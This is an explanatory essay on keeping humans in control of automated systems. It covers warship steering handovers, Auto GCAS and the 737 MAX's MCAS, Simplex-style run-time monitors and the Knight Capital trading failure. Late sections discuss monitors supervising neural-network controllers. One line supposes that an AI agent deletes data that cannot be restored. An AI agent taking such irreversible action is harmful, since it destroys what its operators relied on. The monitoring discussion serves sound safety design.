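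A spoken handover also has to include the steering mode. The Naval Safety Center's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a near miss in which a sailor took over the helm and assumed the autopilot was on. The ship was in hand steering, and it drifted about 40 degrees off course towards a tug and its tow before the navigator noticed.

### Choosing the moment

Even a good protocol takes a few seconds and can go wrong, so its timing matters. The NTSB concluded that changing the McCain's controls so close to other ships increased the risk of an accident, and it advises against such changes during risky manoeuvres unless they are unavoidable.

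Sanchez could have divided the work between the two stations at a quieter time. He had been on the bridge since 01:15, and when he changed the steering mode at 04:36, the tanker was still about 18 minutes from appearing on the radar. Dividing the work then would have given the crew time to notice that steering control had moved and to move it back.

He had also planned to bring in the specialised team for entering port at 06:00, about 40 minutes after the ship entered the channel. He wanted his sailors to have another hour of sleep, partly because he had heard how exhausted the crew of another destroyer, USS Fitzgerald, had been before its fatal collision two months earlier. But the plan would have replaced everyone in a key position while the ship was in heavy traffic. The Navy thought that a collision would have been unlikely if the team had come on before the ship reached the strait.

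Forbidding every handover near danger would be too strict. The helmsman was already overloaded, and leaving him alone with both tasks was also risky. But Sanchez had options that did not involve moving controls between stations. The sailor he assigned to the lee helm had been steering until shortly before, so Sanchez could have put that sailor back at the wheel. He could also have slowed the ship first, while both throttles still moved together.

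### Touchscreens and physical throttles

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with the touchscreen system. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis said this was the most common request in a survey of the fleet, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). He summed up the sailors' message as "just give us the throttles that we can use".

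Sailors' preferences in a survey don't show which controls they operate more safely, but there is a specific reason to agree with them here. Two levers at different angles are easy to see from across a dark bridge, and the sailor holding them can feel the difference. A screen can show the same information, but someone has to look at it. *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers* (Schogol, 2019) reports that the new levers also have a lock that joins them mechanically. The levers supplement the touchscreen rather than replace it.

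Levers would probably have prevented the second mistake on the McCain but not the first. The helmsman already had a physical wheel, and it stopped working because the software was accepting steering commands only from another station. Levers also bring back the Predator's problem of mismatched settings. A screen can avoid this by redrawing its throttles after a transfer.

The Navy planned the first installation for summer 2020, and Miller and colleagues reported a plan to refit 32 destroyers over seven years. The work has been slow. In May 2023, sailors from the Fitzgerald practised on the new throttles at a laboratory in Philadelphia because their ship would not have them until the following year (Sullivan, 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*). It is unclear how many of the 32 ships have them now.

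Meanwhile, the Navy has begun installing another control system, which it owns, starting with the destroyer DDG 119. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, describes it as one of three variants in use. The new system may be an improvement, but the McCain's borrowed sailors had trouble because they had learned on a different console. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* warns that a sailor who qualifies on one version may not be able to operate another safely.

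### Seizing control in an emergency

Requiring acceptance has a drawback for a warship. If a missile hits the bridge, nobody there can press "accept", and a strict two-party rule would leave the ship unable to steer. The same problem arises in any system whose operator may be unconscious or whose console may have frozen.

The McCain's designers had already solved most of this problem with the red buttons. Each let one person take the steering without permission, even in computer-assisted mode, so there was little reason to let an ordinary menu selection do the same. It would be better to require two people for routine transfers and keep a single, conspicuous control for emergencies, which nobody is likely to press while trying to do something else. Pressing it should also set off an alarm at the station that loses control, so that the person there does not mistake the takeover for a failure.

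However, two stations that can each seize control can also take it from each other. Control of the McCain's steering moved between stations three times in 26 seconds. Designers could block a second takeover for, say, 20 seconds after the first, but that would have stopped the bridge from taking back the steering at 05:23:16 and correcting the stern station's order of 33 degrees of left rudder. A fixed order of priority has a similar flaw, since the senior station may be damaged or its crew confused. It seems safer to leave the override available and have one officer say aloud which station should steer.

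The crew also has to know when to stop trying the normal method. On 25 August 2023, the cargo ship BBC Africa was leaving the Houston Ship Channel when its crew transferred steering control from a station at the side of the bridge to the central helm. The rudder swung hard to the left, probably because a small switch at the side station had failed, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Tests before departure had found nothing wrong.

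The chief officer pressed the normal transfer button again several times without success. Insurance Journal reports that the master successfully used the emergency override after about a minute, but the ship still struck a moored vessel. Trying the button again would have been reasonable in open water, but in a narrow channel the crew should have used the override first.

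## Auto GCAS and the 737 MAX: automation that takes control from the pilot

On some aircraft, software can take control from the pilot, much as an emergency button on the McCain let one sailor take the steering from another. Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, pulls the aircraft out of a dive just before it would hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, pushed the nose down because of false sensor readings, and the two crashes that followed killed 346 people.

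### The last-second pull-up

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the turn became a dive and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, ending the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft was flying at 652 knots when the system acted, according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site.

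According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilots who die in crashes fly a working aircraft into the ground. Some are disoriented or concentrating on something else, and others have passed out. Warnings can save a distracted pilot, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to them.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. The recovery is a roll to wings-level and a 5g pull-up. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move together as the last moment to recover approaches, and when they meet, the autopilot takes over. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's report of a flight in a 1998 test version, describes a voice announcing "You got it!" once the aircraft was pointing safely above the terrain.

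### Why preventing crashes comes third

The system has three design rules, which Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, lists in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and they would soon do so if it kept interrupting them. The first rule requires the system to do nothing when it cannot tell whether acting would help. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives the example of unreliable data about the aircraft's attitude (its orientation). Software that acted on bad attitude data could pull an inverted aircraft into the ground. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that the recovery must not injure the pilot,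 damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and that the pilot must be able to intervene.

To apply the second rule, engineers had to find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew towards terrain and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had acted earlier or later than they intended. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that comfort limit and the last moment at which a full-strength recovery would still clear the ground. If the system acts within that time, a conscious pilot would normally have pulled up already.

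The software also has to recognise when a pilot means to approach the ground. The 1998 version went on standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear.

The test team at first let pilots override the recovery by moving the stick. They found that an override lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude, because a small movement in the wrong direction interrupted the pull-up. They then locked pilots out of roll and yaw during a recovery but let them pull up harder. Pilots could still cancel the whole manoeuvre with a switch at the base of the stick, or by pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force (about 85 newtons). Pilots therefore kept the final decision but were less likely to override the recovery by accident.

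By the end of testing in 2010, the system had performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. It entered service in 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports Lockheed Martin's count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. Counting saves takes some judgement, because a distracted pilot might have looked up in time without the system, but the student in Arizona had little chance of recovering by himself. The US Navy is about to start fitting Auto GCAS to two types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

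Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms contributed most to their trust in Auto GCAS. One of the researchers, Skoog, managed the project, and test pilots see far more of a system's development than ordinary pilots do. The researchers also warned that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively and use the arrowheads to judge how low they can go.

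### How late is too late?

Suppose an F-16 is descending at 150 metres per second. In a 5g pull-up, gravity cancels about 1g, which leaves a net upward acceleration of roughly 40 metres per second squared. The height lost before the descent stops is

*sink rate² ÷ (2 × net upward acceleration) = 150² ÷ 80 ≈ 281 metres*

The pull-up takes 3.75 seconds. A half-second delay before it begins adds 75 metres, for a total of 356 metres. The calculation assumes that the aircraft is already upright and reaches full acceleration immediately. An inverted aircraft would first need about a second to roll upright at the 1998 version's rate of 180 degrees per second, and could fall about another 150 metres.

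| Sink rate | Height lost in the pull-up | With a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 31 m | 56 m |
| 150 m/s | 281 m | 356 m |
| 275 m/s | 945 m | 1,083 m |

The last row is close to the sink rate in a simulated blackout during the 1998 flight. No single trigger height would work for all three. A 400-metre trigger would interrupt every low-level mission and still act far too late in the steepest dive. Skoog's team therefore measured safety as the number of seconds left before a recovery would fail.

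If pilots pull up with about 1.5 seconds to spare, the typical figure in the 1998 report, the nuisance budget at 150 metres per second is 225 metres of height. The system should then start the pull-up between 506 and 281 metres above the ground. A half-second delay uses a third of that budget.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and are mounted further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings produce lift that pushes the nose up and makes the control column easier to pull. Certification rules require the column to become harder to pull as an aircraft approaches a stall, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down.

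It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. They normally use thumb switches that run an electric motor, but they can also turn a hand wheel connected to the stabiliser by cables.

MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. If the angle of attack seemed too high, it moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than half of the available nose-down travel, in about nine seconds. The aircraft had two vanes that measured the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

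MCAS stopped when a pilot used the thumb switches, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them, so a vane stuck at a high reading could trigger it repeatedly. Any movement the pilot did not reverse stayed in place. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot corrected 2 degrees, the stabiliser would be 2 degrees out of position after four rounds. Pulling on the column, which interrupted automatic nose-down trim on older 737s, did not stop MCAS.

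Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a problem they already trained for, and respond within about four seconds.

### Two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with an angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated the vane, and mechanics had fitted it the day before. From take-off, a false stall warning shook the captain's control column, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. Extending the flaps again stopped it, but the crew then retracted them.

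The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times over about six minutes and kept the aircraft roughly level. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much nose-up trim he had been using. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight. With a third pilot in the cockpit, that crew switched off the electric trim and flew to Jakarta, trimming with the hand wheel. Pilots could therefore overcome the fault, but this crew did not fully report it, so the next crew had little warning.

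After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to respond to such a fault by disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa.

| Approximate time after MCAS first acted | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds |
| 20 s | MCAS acts again after the captain has partly corrected the trim |
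| 35 s | The first officer suggests the cutout switches, and the crew use them |
| 1 min 50 s | The first officer tries the hand wheel and says it is not working |
| 3 min 10 s | The crew, having apparently restored electric power, make two brief nose-up corrections |
| 3 min 20 s | MCAS acts for the last time |
| Under 4 min | The aircraft crashes, killing all 157 people on board |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the thumb switches, which left the crew only the hand wheel for adjusting the trim. Air loads on the tail made the wheel hard to turn, and the captain increased those loads by pulling back on the column to keep the nose up. The loads grow with the square of speed, so with the tail surfaces in the same position they are 1.85 times as large at 340 knots, the aircraft's normal limit, as at 250 knots. The aircraft was flying faster than that limit, with its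 engines still at take-off thrust.

American and French investigators accepted that MCAS was central to the crash but said the Ethiopian final report did not adequately cover how the crew managed thrust and speed. Their criticism is reasonable, since a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim. But a false stall warning discourages pilots from reducing thrust, and Boeing's safety case depended on pilots diagnosing the fault, which they had to do while distracted by several other warnings.

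### What regulators changed

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to return in November 2020, after requiring changes to the software, displays, wiring, procedures and training. Pilots now practise with MCAS in a simulator, and the display alerts them when the two angle-of-attack vanes disagree. The European regulator followed in January 2021. It also allowed pilots to silence a false stick shaker and pressed Boeing to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data.

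| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor check | Does nothing if it cannot verify essential data | Relied on one vane | Switches off for the flight if the two vanes disagree by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Acts again only if it predicts another collision | Could act five seconds after each correction | Acts once each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
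| Pilot's override | A switch on the stick | Cutout switches that also disabled electric trim | Pulling on the column is always enough to counter it |

The revised MCAS comes much closer to following the rule that automation should first do no harm. It can still fail to act when needed, but pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it.

### Switching between a complex and a simple controller

The same problem arises when one automated system supervises another. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a design called Simplex, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller performs better, but its software is too complicated to prove safe. A monitor lets it run and switches to the simple controller before recovery becomes impossible.

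Hobbs and colleagues class Simplex as a form of run-time assurance, which means checking and correcting a controller's commands while the system operates. Engineers can change the complex controller in Simplex without repeating the safety proof, because the proof depends on the monitor and the simple controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want designers to have some confidence in the complex controller. Auto GCAS is another example of run-time assurance, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

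The monitor needs a definition of the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

For the diving F-16, we can describe the region with one number:

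*spare height = height − height lost in the recovery*

At 400 metres with a sink rate of 150 metres per second, the spare height is 119 metres, ignoring any delay. At 250 metres and the same sink rate, it is minus 31 metres, so the aircraft will crash even if the pull-up starts at once. The boundary of the region is where the spare height reaches zero. A monitor that checks ten times a second needs some margin, because the aircraft falls 15 metres between checks.

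Few systems have such a simple formula. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general test. Software simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state for a fixed time. The current state is recoverable if the simulated system stays within every limit and ends in a state, such as level flight, where the backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The second condition is needed because a crash could occur just after the simulation ends.

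### When to switch back

Suppose the monitor starts a pull-up when the spare height falls to 20 metres, and returns control as soon as it rises above 20. In an ideal pull-up, the spare height stays at 20 metres until the aircraft stops descending, because the height still needed for recovery shrinks at the same rate as the aircraft's height. A measurement error of a metre could then return control to the complex controller during the recovery. If that controller resumed the dive, the monitor would switch again, and control could pass back and forth many times a second. Each switch might jolt the aircraft, and the interruptions could use up the remaining height.

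A stricter threshold for returning control prevents this. If the monitor waits until the aircraft has 100 metres of spare height, the aircraft has to be climbing before the complex controller regains control. The threshold still cannot prevent another dive. In the 1998 flight, the system twice triggered a second recovery just after the first, once because another peak had come within range.

A minimum wait also stops rapid switching, but the right length depends on the situation. Five seconds is enough at a sink rate of 150 metres per second, when the pull-up takes 3.75 seconds. At 275 metres per second the pull-up takes nearly seven seconds, so a five-second wait would end with the aircraft still diving. A designer can require both a short wait and a safe margin.

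The five-second pause in MCAS did not protect the 737 MAX because the angle-of-attack vane was still giving a false reading when the pause ended. A pause helps when a reading hovers around a threshold, but not when it is consistently false.

A system can also blend the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them. Singletary and colleagues' system, Guardrails, calculates a number between 0 and 1 from the distance to the edge of the recoverable region. At 0 the pilot has full control, and at 1 the backup manoeuvre replaces the pilot's commands. In a simple version, if the pilot commands 1g and the backup commands 5g, a value of 0.25 produces 2g. Like a bumpless transfer, this avoids a sudden jump in the command. However, a gradual loss of authority may be harder for a pilot to notice than a violent pull-up, so the display needs to show how much the software is intervening.

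### When the monitor and the controller share a bad sensor

Verifying the simple controller does not help if its data are wrong. Suppose the F-16's measured height is 200 metres too high. The monitor starts the pull-up at an apparent 301 metres, which should leave 20 metres to spare. The aircraft is really at 101 metres, so it hits the ground while still descending at about 120 metres per second, even though the monitor and controller both worked as designed.

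The monitor can also make the opposite error and intervene when nothing is wrong. The simple controller then takes over a healthy aircraft and may fly it using the same false reading that triggered the takeover. The original MCAS had this weakness, because readings from the same vane both activated it and kept it active.

When two independent sensors disagree, there is usually no way to tell from them alone which one is wrong. The revised MCAS switches itself off in this case. That works because trained pilots are already flying the aircraft, which does not need MCAS to stay in the air. If a monitor is protecting against an unverified controller and there is no pilot, switching off the monitor would be a poor response because it would remove the protection that justified using the controller.

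With a third sensor, a system can take a majority vote, but three sensors of the same type may fail together, as the ice-blocked speed probes on Flight 447 probably did. Combining different kinds of measurement is safer. The 1998 version of Auto GCAS compared the ground profile from its radar altimeter with its stored terrain map. When the aircraft rolled inverted and lost the radar reading, the system relied on its inertial sensors.

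### Supervising learned controllers

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but run-time assurance is more attractive for controllers that use neural networks, because engineers can rarely prove how a large network will behave in every state. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying these controllers.

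Singletary and colleagues designed the Guardrails software to supervise either a human pilot or an AI controller. They and the US Air Force Test Pilot School installed it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, and flew 14 test scenarios in five flights. The pilots tried to break limits on acceleration and altitude and to cross a boundary on the map, and Guardrails prevented this every time.

A human pilot supplied the commands in these flights, so they are only indirect evidence about learned controllers. The mathematics does not depend on where a command comes from, but a learned controller might spend far more time near the limits than a person would, or expose flaws in the aircraft model that a test pilot would not think to look for. The guarantee also assumes that the model and the aircraft's estimate of its own state are accurate.

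The 2025 work on nuisance-free ground avoidance uses a related mathematical tool, control barrier functions, but keeps the F-16's priorities. These would need some adjustment for a learned controller. A pilot might switch off the monitor out of annoyance, but a learned controller would not, so designers can have the monitor intervene earlier. Unnecessary interventions are still a problem because they can keep the controller from finishing its task.

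### When should a machine overrule a pilot?

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) argues that people are responsible for what automated systems do and must therefore always be able to take full control of them. It cites the 737 MAX, whose software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to stop it.

Auto GCAS is a good reason to qualify this rule. A disoriented pilot may be certain that the aircraft is level while it dives, and an unconscious pilot cannot decide anything. If every movement of the stick cancelled the recovery, the system would fail the pilots who need it most. It seems better to let the system act first but give the pilot one deliberate way to stop it.

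The cost of a mistake also matters. Overruling the pilot is worthwhile when

*chance the danger is real × harm prevented > chance it is not × harm caused*

Auto GCAS prevents a nearly certain death, and an unnecessary pull-up is usually just unpleasant. MCAS corrected the feel of the controls in a situation that airline pilots rarely encounter, but a false activation near the ground could destroy the aircraft. MCAS should therefore have required much stronger evidence than Auto GCAS before activating, but Boeing let it activate based on the reading from one angle-of-attack vane.

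The fighter's system would have to be changed for airliners, which are normally designed to withstand about 2.5g and could break apart in a 5g pull-up. The FAA VAIL Project points out that larger aircraft also climb less well and may have to turn away from terrain, so their software has to choose between at least three escape manoeuvres. A gentler recovery must begin earlier, when the pilots are more likely to have the situation under control. That weakens the case for overruling them, and a warning may be better.

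Letting automation take control from the pilot is easiest to justify when the pilot has almost no time left, independent measurements confirm the danger, and the intervention is brief and leaves the aircraft easier to fly. The original MCAS met none of these conditions. It also lacked a usable override. The Lion Air pilots did not know that the software existed. The Ethiopian crew knew about it and switched it off, but doing so also disabled the electric trim they needed to reverse its trim changes.

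## Knight Capital: software too fast to operate by hand

On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, malfunctioned. In about 45 minutes it bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The pilots of the 737 MAX could at least pull on a control column, but no trader could have done the software's work by hand. The staff's control depended on the limits they had set beforehand and on their ability to stop the software and repair the damage.

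The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### The eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten orders for 100 shares each. It had to stop sending orders once the exchanges had filled all 1,000.

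SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the part of Power Peg that counted filled shares and did not test the function again. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg, so that "yes" would start the new function instead. But the technician copying the new code to the eight SMARS servers missed one, and Knight did not require anyone to check. Like the Predator's condition lever, the flag now did different things in different places, starting the new function on seven servers and Power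 Peg on the eighth.

At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them. Staff therefore had almost an hour and a half to intervene, and copying the missing code to one server would probably have been enough to prevent the failure.

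After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and sent orders continuously. In response to 212 small customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but did not pass this to SMARS.

### Removing the code that worked

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. One of their attempted repairs, removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, made the problem worse. Power Peg was still on those servers, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so the seven servers began to malfunction like the eighth. If the orders were spread evenly, the share that reached the defective function rose from one in eight to all of them. The removal must have seemed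 sensible, since the trouble had started on the new code's first day. The SEC does not say when the staff removed the code, so it is unclear how much of the loss the removal caused.

The old version of SMARS had been safe only because nobody was sending it that flag. To restore it safely, staff would first have had to block orders for the new programme. They could instead have copied the new code to the eighth server or switched that server off, but they would have needed to know which server lacked the new code.

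Knight's displays gave its staff little help. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to customers' orders. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring program raised no alarms and did not show the limits, which staff had to know from memory. It also lagged when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

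### Fifteen hundred trades a second

The average pace follows from the SEC's figures:

*4,000,000 trades ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ 1,480 trades a second*

*$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million a minute*

A trader making one trade a second would need 46 days without a break to make 4 million. SMARS made more than 2,200 trades in the 1.5 seconds that an alert driver might need to start braking for a pedestrian. A supervisor asked to approve each trade could not have checked even a small fraction of them.

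Stopping the software is a much easier task, because one command can stop all the trades that would have followed. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, so they grew by about $148 million a minute on average, and the final loss was about 7% of their value. If the positions had grown steadily and the loss had stayed in proportion, an earlier stop would have had these results:

| Trading stops after | Unwanted positions | Loss |
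|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Removing the good code probably increased the losses in the later minutes, so an early stop might have cost even less than this. Although people react too slowly to operate the software by hand, someone who took five minutes to understand the situation could still have prevented almost 90% of the loss.

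### What replaces the joystick?

A preset limit that automatically stopped the orders would have been the fastest safeguard. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held the unmatched trades, and at their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have exceeded it in about a second. But nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight knew how to make such a connection, since some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

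An even better limit would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. An order for 1,000 shares should never produce purchases of 2,000, whatever the price. Knight had a limit on the price of each order, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. It also would not have limited the number of trades the software made at acceptable prices.

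Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when SMARS itself malfunctioned. A stop command would have kept SMARS from sending new orders that added to the unwanted positions, but any unfilled orders would have stayed at the exchanges, where someone could still have accepted them. Cancelling those orders, a separate action, would have prevented some further trades but not reversed the ones already made.

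Removing access means that the network or the exchange refuses the program's orders. This works even if the program ignores a stop command, so it is the most dependable of these powers when nobody understands the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A firm that disconnects before cancelling the orders it has already sent may lose the means to cancel them, unless the exchange does so automatically. The crew at Nogales made a similar mistake when they switched off the transmitter they needed to restart the engine.

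Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted about 1% of US share trading, but Knight's customers could trade through other brokers. According to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*, Knight had to send clients to its rivals that day anyway.

People could also have done a small part of SMARS's work by hand. At 30 seconds each, one trader could have entered the 212 orders in under two hours, and four traders in less than half an hour, though they might have missed the opening auction. A trader replacing SMARS has to choose which few orders matter most, unlike a cosmonaut using TORU, who docks the same ship that the computer would have docked.

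Staff should restore an earlier version only after these steps, once the program can no longer reach the market. A wrong diagnosis then only delays the repair, and staff can test the repaired system before they reconnect it. Knight's staff tried to restore an earlier version while the system was trading, so their mistake immediately added to the firm's unwanted shares.

### The shares left over

When SMARS stopped sending orders, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 other companies, it had sold about $3.15 billion more in shares than it had bought, and it would have to buy shares to deliver them. The two positions did not cancel out, because they were in different companies. If the first group had fallen by 1% and the second had risen by 1%, Knight would have lost another $66.5 million, even with its software switched off.

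People therefore still had to close the positions. Knight announced the next day that it had removed the faulty software and traded out of the entire position at a loss of about $440 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Knight Confesses $440 Million Loss, Seeking Alternatives (KCG, BRK-A)* (2012). It later put the trading loss at $461.1 million and took a further $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position, according to Wagner's *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). Within a year Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

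The exchanges, not Knight, had the power to cancel the completed trades. The NYSE examined about 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. The other party to each trade might already have spent the money or resold the shares. CMS's *SEC* (2012) reports that Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said clear rules on which trades could be cancelled had given the market certainty.

Other errors have been easier to undo. A year later, a faulty program at the bank Goldman Sachs flooded the options market with orders for about 20 minutes, and Themis Trading, a brokerage, complained on its blog that the exchanges were going to cancel Goldman's trades after forcing Knight's to stand. In January 2023 the NYSE failed to hold opening auctions in some stocks and decided to cancel about 4,341 trades in 251 of them, according to Markets Media. Whether a trade can be reversed depends largely on the exchange's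 rules and who made the mistake.

### How software differs from physical equipment

| | Knight's software | Physical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 1,500 trades a second | The Progress ship took many minutes to reach Mir |
| Copies | The same fault could run on eight servers | A fault in one aircraft usually affects that aircraft first |
| Visibility | Staff saw only what the displays showed | People on board can often see, hear or feel a fault |
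| Reversibility | Staff could reinstall code, but not reverse trades | A pilot can correct a course, but not undo a collision |
| Stopping | Prevented new trades but left the old ones | Often safe for a car, but not for an aircraft in flight |

The difference in speed is partly a choice. If Knight had limited SMARS to ten trades a second, the fault could have produced only 27,000 trades in 45 minutes, less than 1% of the actual number. But this limit would also have slowed legitimate trading, and customers pay for speed. A limit for each customer order would have interfered less.

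Copying software can spread a fault, but it can also make the fault easier to repair. At Knight, a mistaken instruction spread the fault to seven more servers, and operators could have stopped all eight with a single correct instruction. Mechanics would have to work on each aircraft in a fleet with the same defect. Physical equipment can still share a software fault, as the two 737 MAX crashes show, even if it does not fail everywhere in the same minute.

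How much an operator can see depends on where the operator is as well as on the type of system. The Predator's pilot was on the ground and relied on his displays as much as Knight's staff did.

The contrast is weakest when software has lasting effects outside the computer. A program that sends irreversible payments can do permanent harm in less than a second, and an AI agent may delete data that can't be restored. Software that runs machinery may also be unsafe to stop, so before adding a stop button, a designer needs to know what will keep moving after someone presses it. Shutting down SMARS left Knight with a financial risk, but shutting down the computers that fly an aircraft could kill everyone on board. Designs such as Simplex keep a second controller ready for this reason.

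### The market access rule

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have systems that reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker cannot leave them to a customer. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

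Under the rule, people exercise control by choosing limits, which the software applies. The rule does not require anyone to approve or watch orders. This approach suits a system that makes 1,500 trades a second, but it relies on someone having anticipated the failure that occurs.

Knight's reviews concluded that the firm complied with the rule, but they did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" for complying, a drafting error he did not notice. The certificate was meant to make someone answerable, but a signature alone cannot meet the tracing condition because it does not give the signer any understanding of the system.

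Knight had also missed a warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for different reasons.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). That was less than 3% of what the fault had already cost. Some firms still set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds, according to a report by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, summarised in FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. A very high threshold stops nothing until the damage is severe, while a very low one blocks ordinary business and encourages staff to raise it.

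### Halting a market and reopening it

Exchanges have their own protection, which is triggered by price movements regardless of which firm causes them. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes limit up-limit down, the system for individual stocks, which blocks trades too far from the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company whose average is $25, the permitted band is 5% either side, from $23.75 to $26.25. If the best offer to buy reaches the top of the band, or the best offer to sell reaches the bottom, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw it. Otherwise trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

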